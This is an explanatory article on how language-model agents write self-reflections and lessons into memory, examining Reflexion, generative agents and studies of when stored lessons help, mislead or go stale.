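# Lessons written into memory by self-reflecting language-model agents

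## What a language-model agent keeps from one task to the next

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a task, writes an action such as a command or a click, receives the result and writes the next action, until it finishes or the surrounding program stops it. These agents change software, fill in web forms and search company files. Some also write down apparent lessons from a task and read those notes before later tasks.

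Language-model agents need the notes because using a model normally doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The model's output depends on those weights and on the text in its input. During a session, which is one continuous run of the model, the input grows to hold the instructions, every action so far and every result, so the agent can change course halfway through a task. When the session ends, anything a program hasn't saved elsewhere is lost. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that each session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take in at once.

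Anything an agent carries from one task to the next must be in the next task's input as text. In Claude Code, the model keeps its own folder of notes, and the program loads the start of the folder's index file (200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first) into every new conversation. The model treats these notes as context, and nothing forces it to follow them.

Some systems do change the model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes one that trains a user's facts into the model. Reading such a memory adds almost no overhead, but the model loses facts as they age and cannot detect when a fact was never recorded, so the proposed design keeps a text store beside the weights. According to Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents stay with text because a single fact is hard to find in the weights or delete from them, and each new fact requires more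 training.

### The cycle

In an invented example, an office agent has to upload a signed contract to a client's folder on a document-sharing site. The file is a 40-megabyte scan named "Contract (signed).pdf". The agent tries to upload it twice, and both times the site displays "Upload failed" without giving a reason. The agent then makes a compressed copy of 9 megabytes, names it "contract.pdf" and uploads that, and the site displays "Upload complete". The site rejects every file above 25 megabytes, but the limit appears nowhere on the screen.

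An agent that learns from such an afternoon goes through six steps.

1. It acts. The full record of the attempt, with observations, reasoning, actions and results, is its trajectory. If the agent may start the same task over, each attempt is a trial.
2. Someone or something judges the attempt. This verdict can come from a person, from a program that inspects the end state, or from the same model that did the work, which makes it a self-grade. Often it is binary feedback, a bare "success" or "failure".
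3. The model reads the record and the verdict and writes a conclusion. "Reflection" is the name for this step and also for the text that comes out of it.
4. A program puts the text into a memory store outside the model.
5. When a new task arrives, retrieval selects the stored text to show the model. Some systems show everything, others only the few notes closest in meaning to the task.
6. The agent acts again, with the old conclusion in its input.

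In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a single prompt is used to write lessons into memory. The model receives the record of one household task in a text-based simulation, already marked SUCCESS or FAIL, and must write reusable entries or reply that it found nothing useful. The program stores these entries unchanged and later adds them to the instructions of an agent with a new task. Other designs reflect on many records at once. For example, the generative agents of 2023 were simulated townspeople who formed general beliefs about each other from long lists of observations.

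Du writes the cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The upper line gives the action a, which the model π chooses from the current input x, the goals g and whatever retrieval R draws from the memory M. The lower line is the update U, which builds the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward r. According to Du, one bad entry can spoil the memory for many steps, because memory shapes each action and the action determines what there is to write about next.

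### Raw episode, summary, lesson

A program could save the contract afternoon in several forms. The simplest is the unchanged trajectory, or raw episode. This is close to what *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls an episodic trace, which consists of conversation turns, tool calls, outputs, and the timestamps that order them. A raw episode is complete but long. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of web-agent runs with a median length of 103,886 tokens, or word pieces, about as much text as a novel.

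A summary is shorter than the trajectory: "Two uploads of the 40 MB scan failed. A 9 MB copy with a new name went through." A lesson draws a general conclusion and gives advice: "The site refuses large files. Compress large scans before uploading them there." A reader can check the summary against the trajectory, but the claim that the site refuses large files doesn't appear there. The model inferred it, and the inference may be wrong even if the trajectory is accurate.

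These categories overlap in real systems. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of stored experience for coding agents: the commands with their results, a workflow of the useful steps, a summary, and an "insight" that avoids the details of the task. The summaries include an analysis of why the attempt succeeded or failed, so they contain some of what a lesson would.

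In that comparison, more general memories scored higher. The agents read memories drawn only from benchmarks other than the one being tested, and the score was the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries, averaged over six benchmarks. GPT-5-mini scored 0.523 without memory, 0.534 with trajectories, 0.538 with workflows, 0.546 with summaries and 0.560 with insights. These differences are small, and each benchmark had at most 100 sampled tasks, but insights also helped the two other models that Kim and colleagues tried.

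Yang and colleagues found the opposite order. They asked a model factual questions about pages that a web agent had visited earlier, and the raw page helped more than a summary or a structured record of it, even when the total input length was the same. The two results are compatible, because answering a question about a project's budget requires the figure, which a summary may omit, whereas an agent fixing a program in another codebase gains little from old file names and may copy commands that no longer apply. Sometimes neither form helps. In *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, agents given summaries or trajectories at the start of a run solved 22 to 24 of 99 tasks, compared with 23 for agents with no memory, and this held even when the researchers supplied the trajectory they had labelled as the relevant one.

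### The four parts of a lesson

Written out in full, the lesson from the contract has four parts:

- a report of what happened: two uploads of the scan failed, and a smaller copy with a new name went through;
- a verdict: the task succeeded;
- a diagnosis, which gives the reason: the site refuses large files;
- advice with a scope, the range of situations it is meant for: compress large scans before uploading them to this site.

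Human organisations split their lessons in much the same way. NATO's *Lessons Learned* sets out a format of observation, discussion, conclusion and recommendation, in which the conclusion must state the root cause. NATO also separates a "lesson identified", which has a root cause and a proposed remedy, from a "lesson learned", whose remedy someone has approved and put into practice. Many agents don't wait for approval, so a lesson goes straight into the store and takes effect the next time the agent retrieves it.

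Agents seldom write out all four parts. They often record only the advice, sometimes with a reason. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), systems that store lessons usually keep each one as a statement with no indication of how uncertain it is. Keeping the parts separate still helps, because any one of them can be wrong while the others are right.

Suppose the agent correctly guesses that a size limit caused an error, but writes in its note that the site's error message mentioned the limit, when the message gave no reason. The advice in the note works, but the false report is harmful because anyone who reads it later will mistake a guess for something the site confirmed.

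Or suppose the agent put the copy into the folder of another client with a similar name. The note describes each upload accurately, and its advice to compress large files is good, since the site does refuse them. The note is wrong only in recording the task as a success, because the intended client doesn't have the contract.

The diagnosis is the easiest part to get wrong here. On the third attempt the agent changed both the file's size and its name, so the record fits a size limit and a ban on brackets equally well, and the agent may write that the site rejects names with brackets. The advice "Upload a compressed copy with a plain name" works even if that diagnosis is wrong, because it covers both explanations, but "Remove brackets from file names" fails on the next 40-megabyte scan.

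Finally, the agent may get the events, the verdict and the cause right but write a lesson that is far too broad, such as "compress every file before uploading it anywhere". Following that lesson would be a mistake if the next job were to send photographs to a printer who needs them at full resolution.

### A true lesson and a useful one

A false lesson can still help. In the brackets example, an agent that always uploads small copies with plain names will get its contracts onto the site for years, even though its memory contains a mistaken belief about brackets. There are also real cases in which a true lesson did harm.

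*Hippo* (2026) describes a lesson stored by an agent working on GitLab, a site that hosts software projects. The task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A", and the lesson advised returning N/A if no repository exceeded the threshold. This advice was correct as written, but it didn't explain how to find out whether any repository exceeded the threshold. The agent later retrieved the lesson in three related tasks and answered N/A in each, although qualifying repositories existed. It failed each task in all eight attempts. A later version of the system wrote a different lesson, on how to sort the projects by stars and verify the counts, and the agent succeeded at the same three tasks in all eight attempts. Between the two versions, the developers had filtered out lucky successes and stopped showing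 the reference answer to the model that wrote the lessons, so it is unclear from the comparison which change mattered.

True lessons also go out of date. For *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the most urgent. An agent completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or, without notice, the other. When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, agents succeeded on 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with experience from the same version, and 23% with experience from the other version. The experience in this test was the earlier part of the same conversation, not a condensed lesson, but Xu and colleagues found the same failure with memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills.

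The usual definition of a lesson's usefulness does not depend on whether the lesson is true. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V(S) of a set of lessons S as the agent's average success when S is in its input. The lessons help only if V(S) is greater than V(∅), the average success with no lessons. One rule in the paper's experiments told the agent always to supply a concrete, non-empty answer when it closed a task, but many of the tasks called for no answer. The agent gave one anyway in 69.0% of those tasks when its input included such rules, and in 37.5% when it did not. The model that reviewed the lessons had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

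An average over tasks can still hide how much a memory's usefulness varies from one task to another. Yang and colleagues define a memory's usefulness for a given task as the reward with the memory in the input minus the reward without it, all else being equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, memories raised the reward by 0.33 more on questions whose answers they contained than on comparable questions whose answers they did not. When the researchers paired memories with questions at random, adding the memory made the answer wrong in 14.5% of the cases where the model would otherwise have been right, and right in 11.8% of the cases where it would otherwise have been wrong. Some of these changes occur because adding almost any text can change an answer, but the results rule out the idea that a memory is equally useful for every task. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to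 lessons from single episodes, and separately measures the gain on the original task, the gain on similar tasks and the harm on boundary cases.

### Why developers want written lessons

The first attraction of self-written lessons is that they don't require retraining the model. Retraining is expensive, and customers who can reach the model only through a company's interface may be unable to do it. The gains can be large. In a simulated household, one of the settings that Pham and colleagues tested, a file of these lessons raised success from 74.9% to 97.5%. In another setting, with the same model and the same method of writing, the lessons lowered success by 69.6 points.

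Lessons are also short, so many can fit in a space too small for one trajectory. People can read them too, an advantage that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) claimed for *Reflexion*, in which an agent writes diagnoses of its failed attempts. Users of Claude Code can open the model's notes in a text editor and correct or delete them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), whose agent keeps its memory in similar files, predicts that such memory will stay valuable even as context windows grow, because people can inspect and edit it.

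A lesson can be easy to read but hard to check, though. Someone who finds "the site rejects names with brackets" in the office agent's store would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Even the trajectory leaves both explanations open, so finding the mistake would take a test with a small file that has brackets in its name. The agent will not run this test by accident, since it now removes the brackets every time. Du makes the same point about an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to a web service always fails. That agent stops making the call, so it never collects the evidence against its own note. The questions for any agent that learns this way are therefore when its lessons match what happened and what follows when they do not.

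## Reflexion: written diagnoses of failed attempts

Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion in 2023 as a method for agents that may attempt the same task several times. After each failed trial, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead, and the next trial begins with that account in the input. The agent uses each lesson only in later trials of the same task, whereas some later systems write rules for tasks the agent hasn't seen. Many later studies of written lessons extend Reflexion or use it as a baseline.

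### The loop

A Reflexion agent has three components, which can all be the same language model with different instructions. One of them, the evaluator, can also be an ordinary program.

- The actor attempts the task. In the household tasks, for instance, it used ReAct, an earlier method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action.
- The evaluator judges the trajectory and returns a verdict, usually just success or failure.
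- The self-reflection model reads the failed trajectory, the verdict and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.

A run goes as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task with an empty memory.
2. The evaluator judges the attempt. If the verdict is success, the run ends.
3. If the verdict is failure, the self-reflection model writes a diagnosis and a new plan, and the program adds this text to the memory.
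4. The program resets the task to its starting state, and the actor tries again with the memory in its input.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until an attempt passes or the trials run out.

In symbols, the reflection after trial t is

srₜ = M_sr(τₜ, rₜ, mem)

where M_sr is the self-reflection model, τₜ the trajectory, rₜ the verdict and mem the reflections already in memory. Apart from the randomness in the model's output, mem is the only thing that differs from one trial to the next. Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement learning". Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to adjust the weights, and Reflexion uses it to prompt a paragraph of advice.

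The memory holds only the last three reflections for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming, because the models of 2023 could process little text at once. When the memory is full, each new reflection replaces the oldest.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark paper, reprints the instructions given to the self-reflection model for question answering. They state that the model failed, either by giving a wrong answer or by running out of steps, and direct it to "diagnose a possible reason for failure" and devise a plan. Nothing in the loop tests this possible reason before the next trial, when the actor reads it as a plain statement of what went wrong.

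### Where the verdicts came from

The evaluators differed from one benchmark to the next, and some of them had information that an agent at work would lack.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates a household in which an agent types commands such as "open drawer 6" and reads what happens. The simulator reports when a task is complete. Shinn and colleagues used either a hand-written rule or a language model that classified the trajectory to decide that a trial had failed. The rule stopped the agent when it kept repeating an action with the same result or passed 30 actions. This is a reasonable way to notice that an agent is stuck, but it does not show why, since an agent can pass 30 actions because it misread the task or because the mug was in the last drawer it searched.

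HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The evaluator compared the agent's answer with the true one and accepted only an exact match. Outside a benchmark there is usually no answer key. The key triggers a reflection when the answer is wrong and ends the run as soon as it is right, so the agent can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) shows how much this can matter. When GPT-3.5 revised its answers to commonsense questions and the key determined when to stop, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model decided for itself, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. Those experiments used a simpler procedure than Reflexion, and accuracy on HotpotQA changed by only a few points, but they are a reason to be careful with any result that depends on a key.

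Exact matching is also error-prone. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *MAR* that it often rejected clearly correct answers over punctuation, word order or a synonym. In one of their traces, the agent's first answer was right in meaning but the environment marked it wrong, so a reflection written at that point would have to explain a failure that didn't happen.

For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. It read the problem description, proposed inputs with expected outputs, and kept up to six tests that were valid code. A program then ran the solution against them. Running the tests is objective, but the model that wrote the solution also wrote the expected outputs, so the result is close to the model grading itself. The final score came from the benchmark's hidden tests.

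### The results of 2023

The comparison column gives the same model without reflections. On ALFWorld, HotpotQA and WebShop that agent could also retry its failed tasks.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | 34% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
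| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| WebShop, 100 shopping requests | 34% | 35% |

On ALFWorld, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 tasks in up to 12 trials. Without reflection, the agent solved 63% in a single trial, and retrying stopped helping at about 75%.

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and Reflexion's 91.0% drew a lot of attention because GPT-4 alone had scored 80.1%. The result is now mostly of historical interest because newer models score higher on the first attempt, without reflection. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.1% for GPT-4o and 94.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

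Other people who ran the code reproduced Reflexion's main gains, though the gains were somewhat smaller. Ozer and colleagues saw scores rise from 32% to 44% on HotpotQA and from 81.7% to 89.4% on HumanEval. They also noticed that on difficult problems the reflections tended to repeat the original misconception, and that the same off-by-one errors recurred from trial to trial.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether a written diagnosis helps more than the record of the failed attempt alone. They gave the agent the supporting Wikipedia text for each HotpotQA question, so it only had to reason. They then compared an agent that saw its last trajectory with one that saw both the trajectory and a reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The comparison is fairly clean, since both agents knew what they had tried and that it had failed. Attempts were checked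 against an answer key, so every reflection followed a verdict from outside the model.

### The loss on MBPP

Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems that are no harder for GPT-4 than HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests the agent wrote for itself. Among the programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without sending it to the self-reflection model.

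This explains why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but it can't by itself explain a loss. If a wrong first program passes the agent's tests, the agent submits the same program that GPT-4 would have submitted without Reflexion, so the score doesn't change. To fall below the baseline, the agent has to replace correct programs with wrong ones, which requires correct programs to fail its tests. Of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues considered this the lesser danger, because the model can identify a wrong test in its reflection and leave the program unchanged. The MBPP score suggests that it didn't always do so, although some of the three-point loss may be chance.

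The Rust results also show that the share of false passes can't fully explain Reflexion's performance. On the Rust version of MBPP, about 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, nearly the same share as in Python, yet Reflexion gained 4.5 points in Rust.

Chen and colleagues also question the programming results. They say Reflexion checked each program against the hidden tests before repairing it. That would have protected correct programs from harmful repairs and raised the scores above what an agent could achieve alone. It would also make the MBPP loss harder to explain, since repairs couldn't have broken correct programs. In their own experiments, without that protection, repairs based on self-written tests did poorly on HumanEval and MBPP but showed some promise on harder competition problems. With correct tests and details of each failure, two rounds of repair raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's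 HumanEval score from 94.5% to 97.6%, so the models could repair programs when the test results were right.

Self-written tests remain a weak measure of success, even for much stronger models on larger jobs. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents add features to a program in stages. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of the stages, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests. The rate over all stages was 50.4%, so passing the agent's own tests barely predicted passing the hidden ones. After a failed stage, the rate was 24.5%, which is a problem for a method that relies on self-written tests most after a failure.

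In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, wrote test suites from a specification, and the researchers ran the suites against a correct program written by a human. The program passed in only 30% to 56% of cases. It passed Fable 5's suites most often, but those suites caught only 13% of incorrect programs, an estimate based on seven repositories. An agent that reflects on such test results would often diagnose nonexistent faults in working code.

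### Reflection against a plain retry

A Reflexion agent gets more tries than an agent that makes a single attempt, receives a verdict after each try, and writes a reflection. Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of two of these differences separately on the 50 hard Rust problems.

| Own tests | Written reflection | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 60% (30 problems) |
| no | yes | 52% (26 problems) |
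| yes | no | 60% (30 problems) |
| yes | yes | 68% (34 problems) |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept reflecting and editing through every round, and some of the edits broke working programs. With tests but no reflection, the agent saw which tests had failed but didn't use that information in its repairs, and the score stayed at the baseline. Only tests and reflection together improved the score. Each step between scores in the table is a difference of four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the drop to 52% is consistent with the losses from self-correction without an answer key.

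The method also needs a capable model. Shinn and colleagues found that StarChat-beta, a small open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Apparently, a model that misses a bug while writing a program also misses it when reflecting on the failure.

The original experiments are less convincing on the value of trying again. On HotpotQA, the 2023 baseline agent retried the questions it had answered wrong and got none of them right. In the printed example, it made the same two searches each time and received the same results. Almost any new text in the input could help such an agent by making it do something different, whether or not the text correctly diagnosed the failure.

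Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, and plain retries did much better this time. Both agents shared the same first trial. After a failure, one continued with reflections while the other started afresh with no memory of the attempt. On HotpotQA, the agent without memory rose from 36% to 50% in five trials, and the one with reflections finished at 49%. On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections led by 76.1% to 74.6% after six trials. It solved 15 tasks that the other agent missed and missed 13 that the other solved. The best result, 81.3%, came from an agent that wrote reflections after every failure but saw them before only about three quarters of its later trials. Bai and colleagues take this to mean that a reflection can keep the agent fixed on one explanation of the failure when a fresh start would have found another approach.

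The advantage also depends on the model. On MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks, reflections raised success by 1.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.4 points with GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it by 1.3 points with GLM-4.7-FlashX. So the large 2023 gain on ALFWorld was real for the agent tested, but a fair part of it may be due to how badly that agent did when it retried without help.

### WebShop and the stated limits

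WebShop is a simulated online store. The agent reads a customer's request, searches the store and buys a product that has to meet every requirement. Shinn and colleagues stopped this experiment after four trials. The reflections weren't helpful. The agent's success rate rose from 33% to 35% with them and from 33% to 34% without them, a difference of one purchase.

Their explanation is that success depended less on the agent's plan than on the store's search results. In ALFWorld the agent can see which cupboards it hasn't opened, so a failed trial leaves it with fewer places to search. In WebShop it has to think of a different search phrase, and a diagnosis of the last purchase doesn't supply one. Reflections sometimes help newer models on WebShop. In the six-trial tests by Bai and colleagues, they raised GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55%, but GLM-4.7-FlashX fell from 50% to 46%.

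Shinn and colleagues name several other limits. The method isn't guaranteed to succeed, since it depends on how well the model or a hand-written rule can judge an attempt. The agent can settle on a mediocre approach and keep refining it. Its memory is limited to a short window, which they suggest replacing with a database. Tests with fixed expected outputs don't suit programs whose output is random, depends on the hardware, or comes from an outside service.

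### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues print two trials of one ALFWorld task, "examine the mug with the desklamp", with the agent's reflection between them. They present this as an example of the agent recognising a flaw in its plan. Judging by the log, though, the agent seems to have misdiagnosed why the first trial failed and succeeded in the second anyway.

In the first trial the agent opens some drawers and then reaches desk 1, where it sees a desk lamp and a mug. It picks up the mug, then writes that it needs to find a desk lamp and tries to go to desk 1, where it already is. The simulator returns "Nothing happens", its standard message when an action fails or changes nothing. The agent walks to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. None of these is a lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one and twice tries to use it. Nothing happens,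 and the trial ends in failure.

In its reflection, the agent attributes this to the order of its search: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It adds that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there, find the lamp and then look for the mug.

The order of the search can hardly have been the problem, because both objects were on the same desk. Shridhar and colleagues describe this type of task as turning on a light while holding the object. The formal goal, which *NeSyPr* (2025) reproduces for a book and a lamp, requires the agent to be at the lamp's location with the lamp on and the book in its hands, so it doesn't matter which object the agent finds first. After picking up the mug, the agent probably needed only one more command to succeed, but it walked away from the lamp.

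In the second trial the agent goes straight to desk 1, where it writes the same plan as before, to find and take a mug and then find and use a desk lamp. It takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. It uses the location from its reflection but doesn't follow the order the reflection recommended. An agent without reflections needed six trials for this task, so the remembered location probably saved some time, though a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

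Shinn and colleagues explain the failure in two ways. In the caption to the log, they accept the agent's explanation about the order. Elsewhere they cite the same log as an example of hallucination, because the agent believed it had found the lamp on desk 2. The second explanation fits the events much better.

The wrong diagnosis may have come from the prompt, in which Shinn and colleagues gave the model two failed trajectories as examples, each with what they call an ideal reflection. One example task was to look at a bowl under a desk lamp, in a room with the same list of furniture as in the mug task. Its reflection contains the sentence "I should have looked for the desklamp then looked for the bowl", and the rest matches the mug reflection almost word for word. Even the useful remark that the lamp was on desk 1 is in the example, and it happened to be true in both rooms.

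The diagnosis in the example doesn't match its own log either. That agent found the lamp first, switched it on at desk 1, picked up a bowl at desk 2 and never carried the bowl back. The "ideal" reflection therefore recommends the order the agent had just followed. If the model learned from this example what to put in a diagnosis, it learned to mention search order in a task where the order is irrelevant.

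A second printed reflection has a similar fault. The question was which role an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. In the first trial the agent looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's lead, who wasn't in the film's cast list, and gave his role as its answer. According to the reflection, it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, the same search that had led to the wrong answer. In the second trial it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and answered correctly. The agent succeeded in both examples without following the faulty advice, but *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports other tasks in Reflexion's released logs where the agent repeated a wrong diagnosis for many trials.

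## Generative agents: general beliefs inferred from many observations

A Reflexion agent writes about one failed attempt at one task, after a verdict. In *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), a language model, the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, decides what 25 characters do and say in a simulated town called Smallville. The characters have no task to pass or fail, so there are no verdicts. Two or three times per game day, the model reads a character's recent experiences and writes general beliefs about that character and its neighbours. Park and colleagues wanted the characters to seem believable to a person watching the town, and they judged the design by that standard.

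### The memory stream

Each character has a memory stream, a list of records in plain English. Most are observations of what the character did or saw, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Reflections and plans go into the same list. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character's job, family and friends, and the program splits it into separate memories that start the stream.

When the program adds a record, the model rates its importance from 1 to 10. The prompt describes importance as the record's "likely poignancy" and gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10. Cleaning a room received a 2 and asking a crush out received an 8. The rating measures emotional weight, so a false rumour about a break-up could score as high as a true one.

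The whole stream didn't fit into the model's input, so the program scores every record against the current situation and shows the model only the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is the stored rating. Relevance is the similarity between the record's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the embedding of the current question. The program rescales each value so that the lowest among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three.

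Suppose someone asks Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, and his memory stream holds only four records. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfgang greets Klaus in the dorm | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 + 0.17 + 0.60 | 1.77 |
| A library desk is empty | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.94 + 0 + 0 | 0.94 |
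| Maria tells Klaus about her research | 20 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 + 0.50 + 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Reflection: Klaus and Maria share a passion for research | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.51 |

The reflection scores nearly twice as high as the conversation it came from. If only two records fit into the prompt, it will contain the reflection and Wolfgang's greeting, but nothing that Maria said. Without the reflection, Wolfgang's greeting would rank first, with a rescaled score of 2.08 against 2.00 for Maria's conversation. In a similar example from the paper, Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often met but only in passing, when he had observations alone, and chose Maria when he also had reflections.

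Reflections probably score higher under this formula. Their general wording resembles that of general questions, and a model is likely to rate a statement about a person's passions as more poignant than an observation of an empty desk. Retrieving a record also resets its recency, which helps frequently used beliefs keep ranking high.

### Writing a reflection

The program produces reflections in five steps.

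1. It adds up the importance ratings of the latest events. When the sum exceeds 150, reflection begins. That takes 76 events rated 2, or 19 events rated 8.
2. The model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes the three most salient general questions they could answer, such as "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?"
3. The program uses each question as a search query and collects the best-matching records, including older reflections.
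4. The model receives these records as a numbered list with the question "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" It has to give the numbers of the records behind each insight.
5. The program stores each insight as a new record, with pointers to the records it cites.

*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes both of the model's steps as summarising. The model first condenses 100 records into three questions, then writes a summary with references. This description fits the format, but the prompts encourage the model to go beyond the records. Asking what Klaus is passionate about presupposes that he is passionate about something, and the last prompt calls for five insights however little the records contain. The prompt in *Auto-Dreamer*, by contrast, let the model reply that it had found nothing useful.

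The threshold of 150 is a design choice, and changing it changes how often a character revises its beliefs. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 25 characters who need water to survive and who can rewrite a description of their own values and moral limits whenever they reflect. In runs of 40 time steps, five characters rewrote their descriptions at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. The first rewrite came at step 18.6 on average with the lowest threshold and at step 35 with the highest. Each threshold had only one run, but it is unsurprising that lower thresholds led to more and earlier rewrites, since they give characters more opportunities to reflect.

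### From a library book to a character trait

Reflections can cite other reflections, so they form a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract claims above them. Park and colleagues draw the tree for an agent named Klaus, with the belief that he is highly dedicated to his research at the top.

Examples from Park and colleagues show how an inferred claim can become stronger. One observation is that Klaus "is reading a book on gentrification". A later list says that he "enjoys reading a book on gentrification", which Park and colleagues identify as an earlier reflection. From this statement and three others, the model infers that he "is dedicated to his research on gentrification". The belief at the top of the tree of reflections is that he is "highly" dedicated.

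The final belief is reasonable for a student who spends hours on a research paper, but a student may read a book only to meet a deadline, and even one who enjoys the book may not be dedicated to research. At any level of the tree, the model can word a belief more strongly without a new observation, much as a task agent can write a rule that goes further than its evidence.

Klaus's beliefs about himself also help produce the evidence for them. Many prompts include a short description of Klaus, which the program updates at intervals by searching his records for his core characteristics, occupation and feelings about his recent progress. A reflection about his dedication matches these searches well. The model uses the description to plan his day, so if he is described as dedicated and has a deadline, he may spend the day at his desk drafting his paper. The program records those hours as observations,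 which the next reflection can cite.

This is mostly useful for a fictional character, because it keeps his behaviour consistent and there is no real Klaus to misdescribe. A character's beliefs about itself can still differ from what it does. In the main *MicroVerse* experiment, 27 of the 111 moral limits that characters added to their descriptions concerned honesty with themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues caution that these statements don't show that the characters' actions changed, and that the model's training may have encouraged such language. Beliefs about other people can also be factually wrong, which matters when an assistant uses the same method to infer what its user likes.

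### What a citation guarantees

The reflection about Klaus's dedication to his research cites records 1, 2, 8 and 15. The program keeps these pointers, so a person can open the four records the model named as its evidence. But according to *Always-On Agents*, few of the reflection systems in its survey keep enough information to identify which reflection caused a mistake.

A pointer doesn't guarantee that the record supports the belief, because the program never checks. The model may also have left out a record that contradicts the belief, such as an afternoon when Klaus avoided the library. The prompt's format puts the record numbers after the insight, so the model writes the belief before it cites the evidence. A cited record may itself be a reflection, and the reader must then follow its pointers to reach the observations.

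*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured how well citations matched the evidence for 400 memories that other systems had written from long conversations. The study compared each memory first with the passages it cited, then with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation. Nearly 60% of the memories that seemed unsupported by their citations had support elsewhere, so a poor citation often means only that the model left out supporting passages. Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported after both comparisons. These figures are approximate because language models made the initial judgements.

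An unsupported memory can consist entirely of true facts that the model has connected wrongly. In an example from the paper, the memory states that a user moved to Boston because of a new job. The conversation might establish both the move and the job, but not that one caused the other. Citations to both facts would be correct, so a reader who checked each one separately would find no mistake. Models that check memories often miss these errors too. The three that Liu and Zhao tested accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported memories.

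### Believability ratings

After two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters, using 25 questions in five categories: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to sudden events and reflection. In the reflection category, for example, they asked what the character would give an acquaintance for her birthday. Five versions of each character answered. One used the full design, and three lacked access to some or all of the memory stream. The fifth was a crowdworker who answered in the character's voice after watching a replay of its life and looking through its memories.

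One hundred raters each watched a replay of one character and could read its memory stream. They then ranked the five versions' answers to one question from each category, from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings that is used to rank players of online games.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
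| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory | 21.21 |

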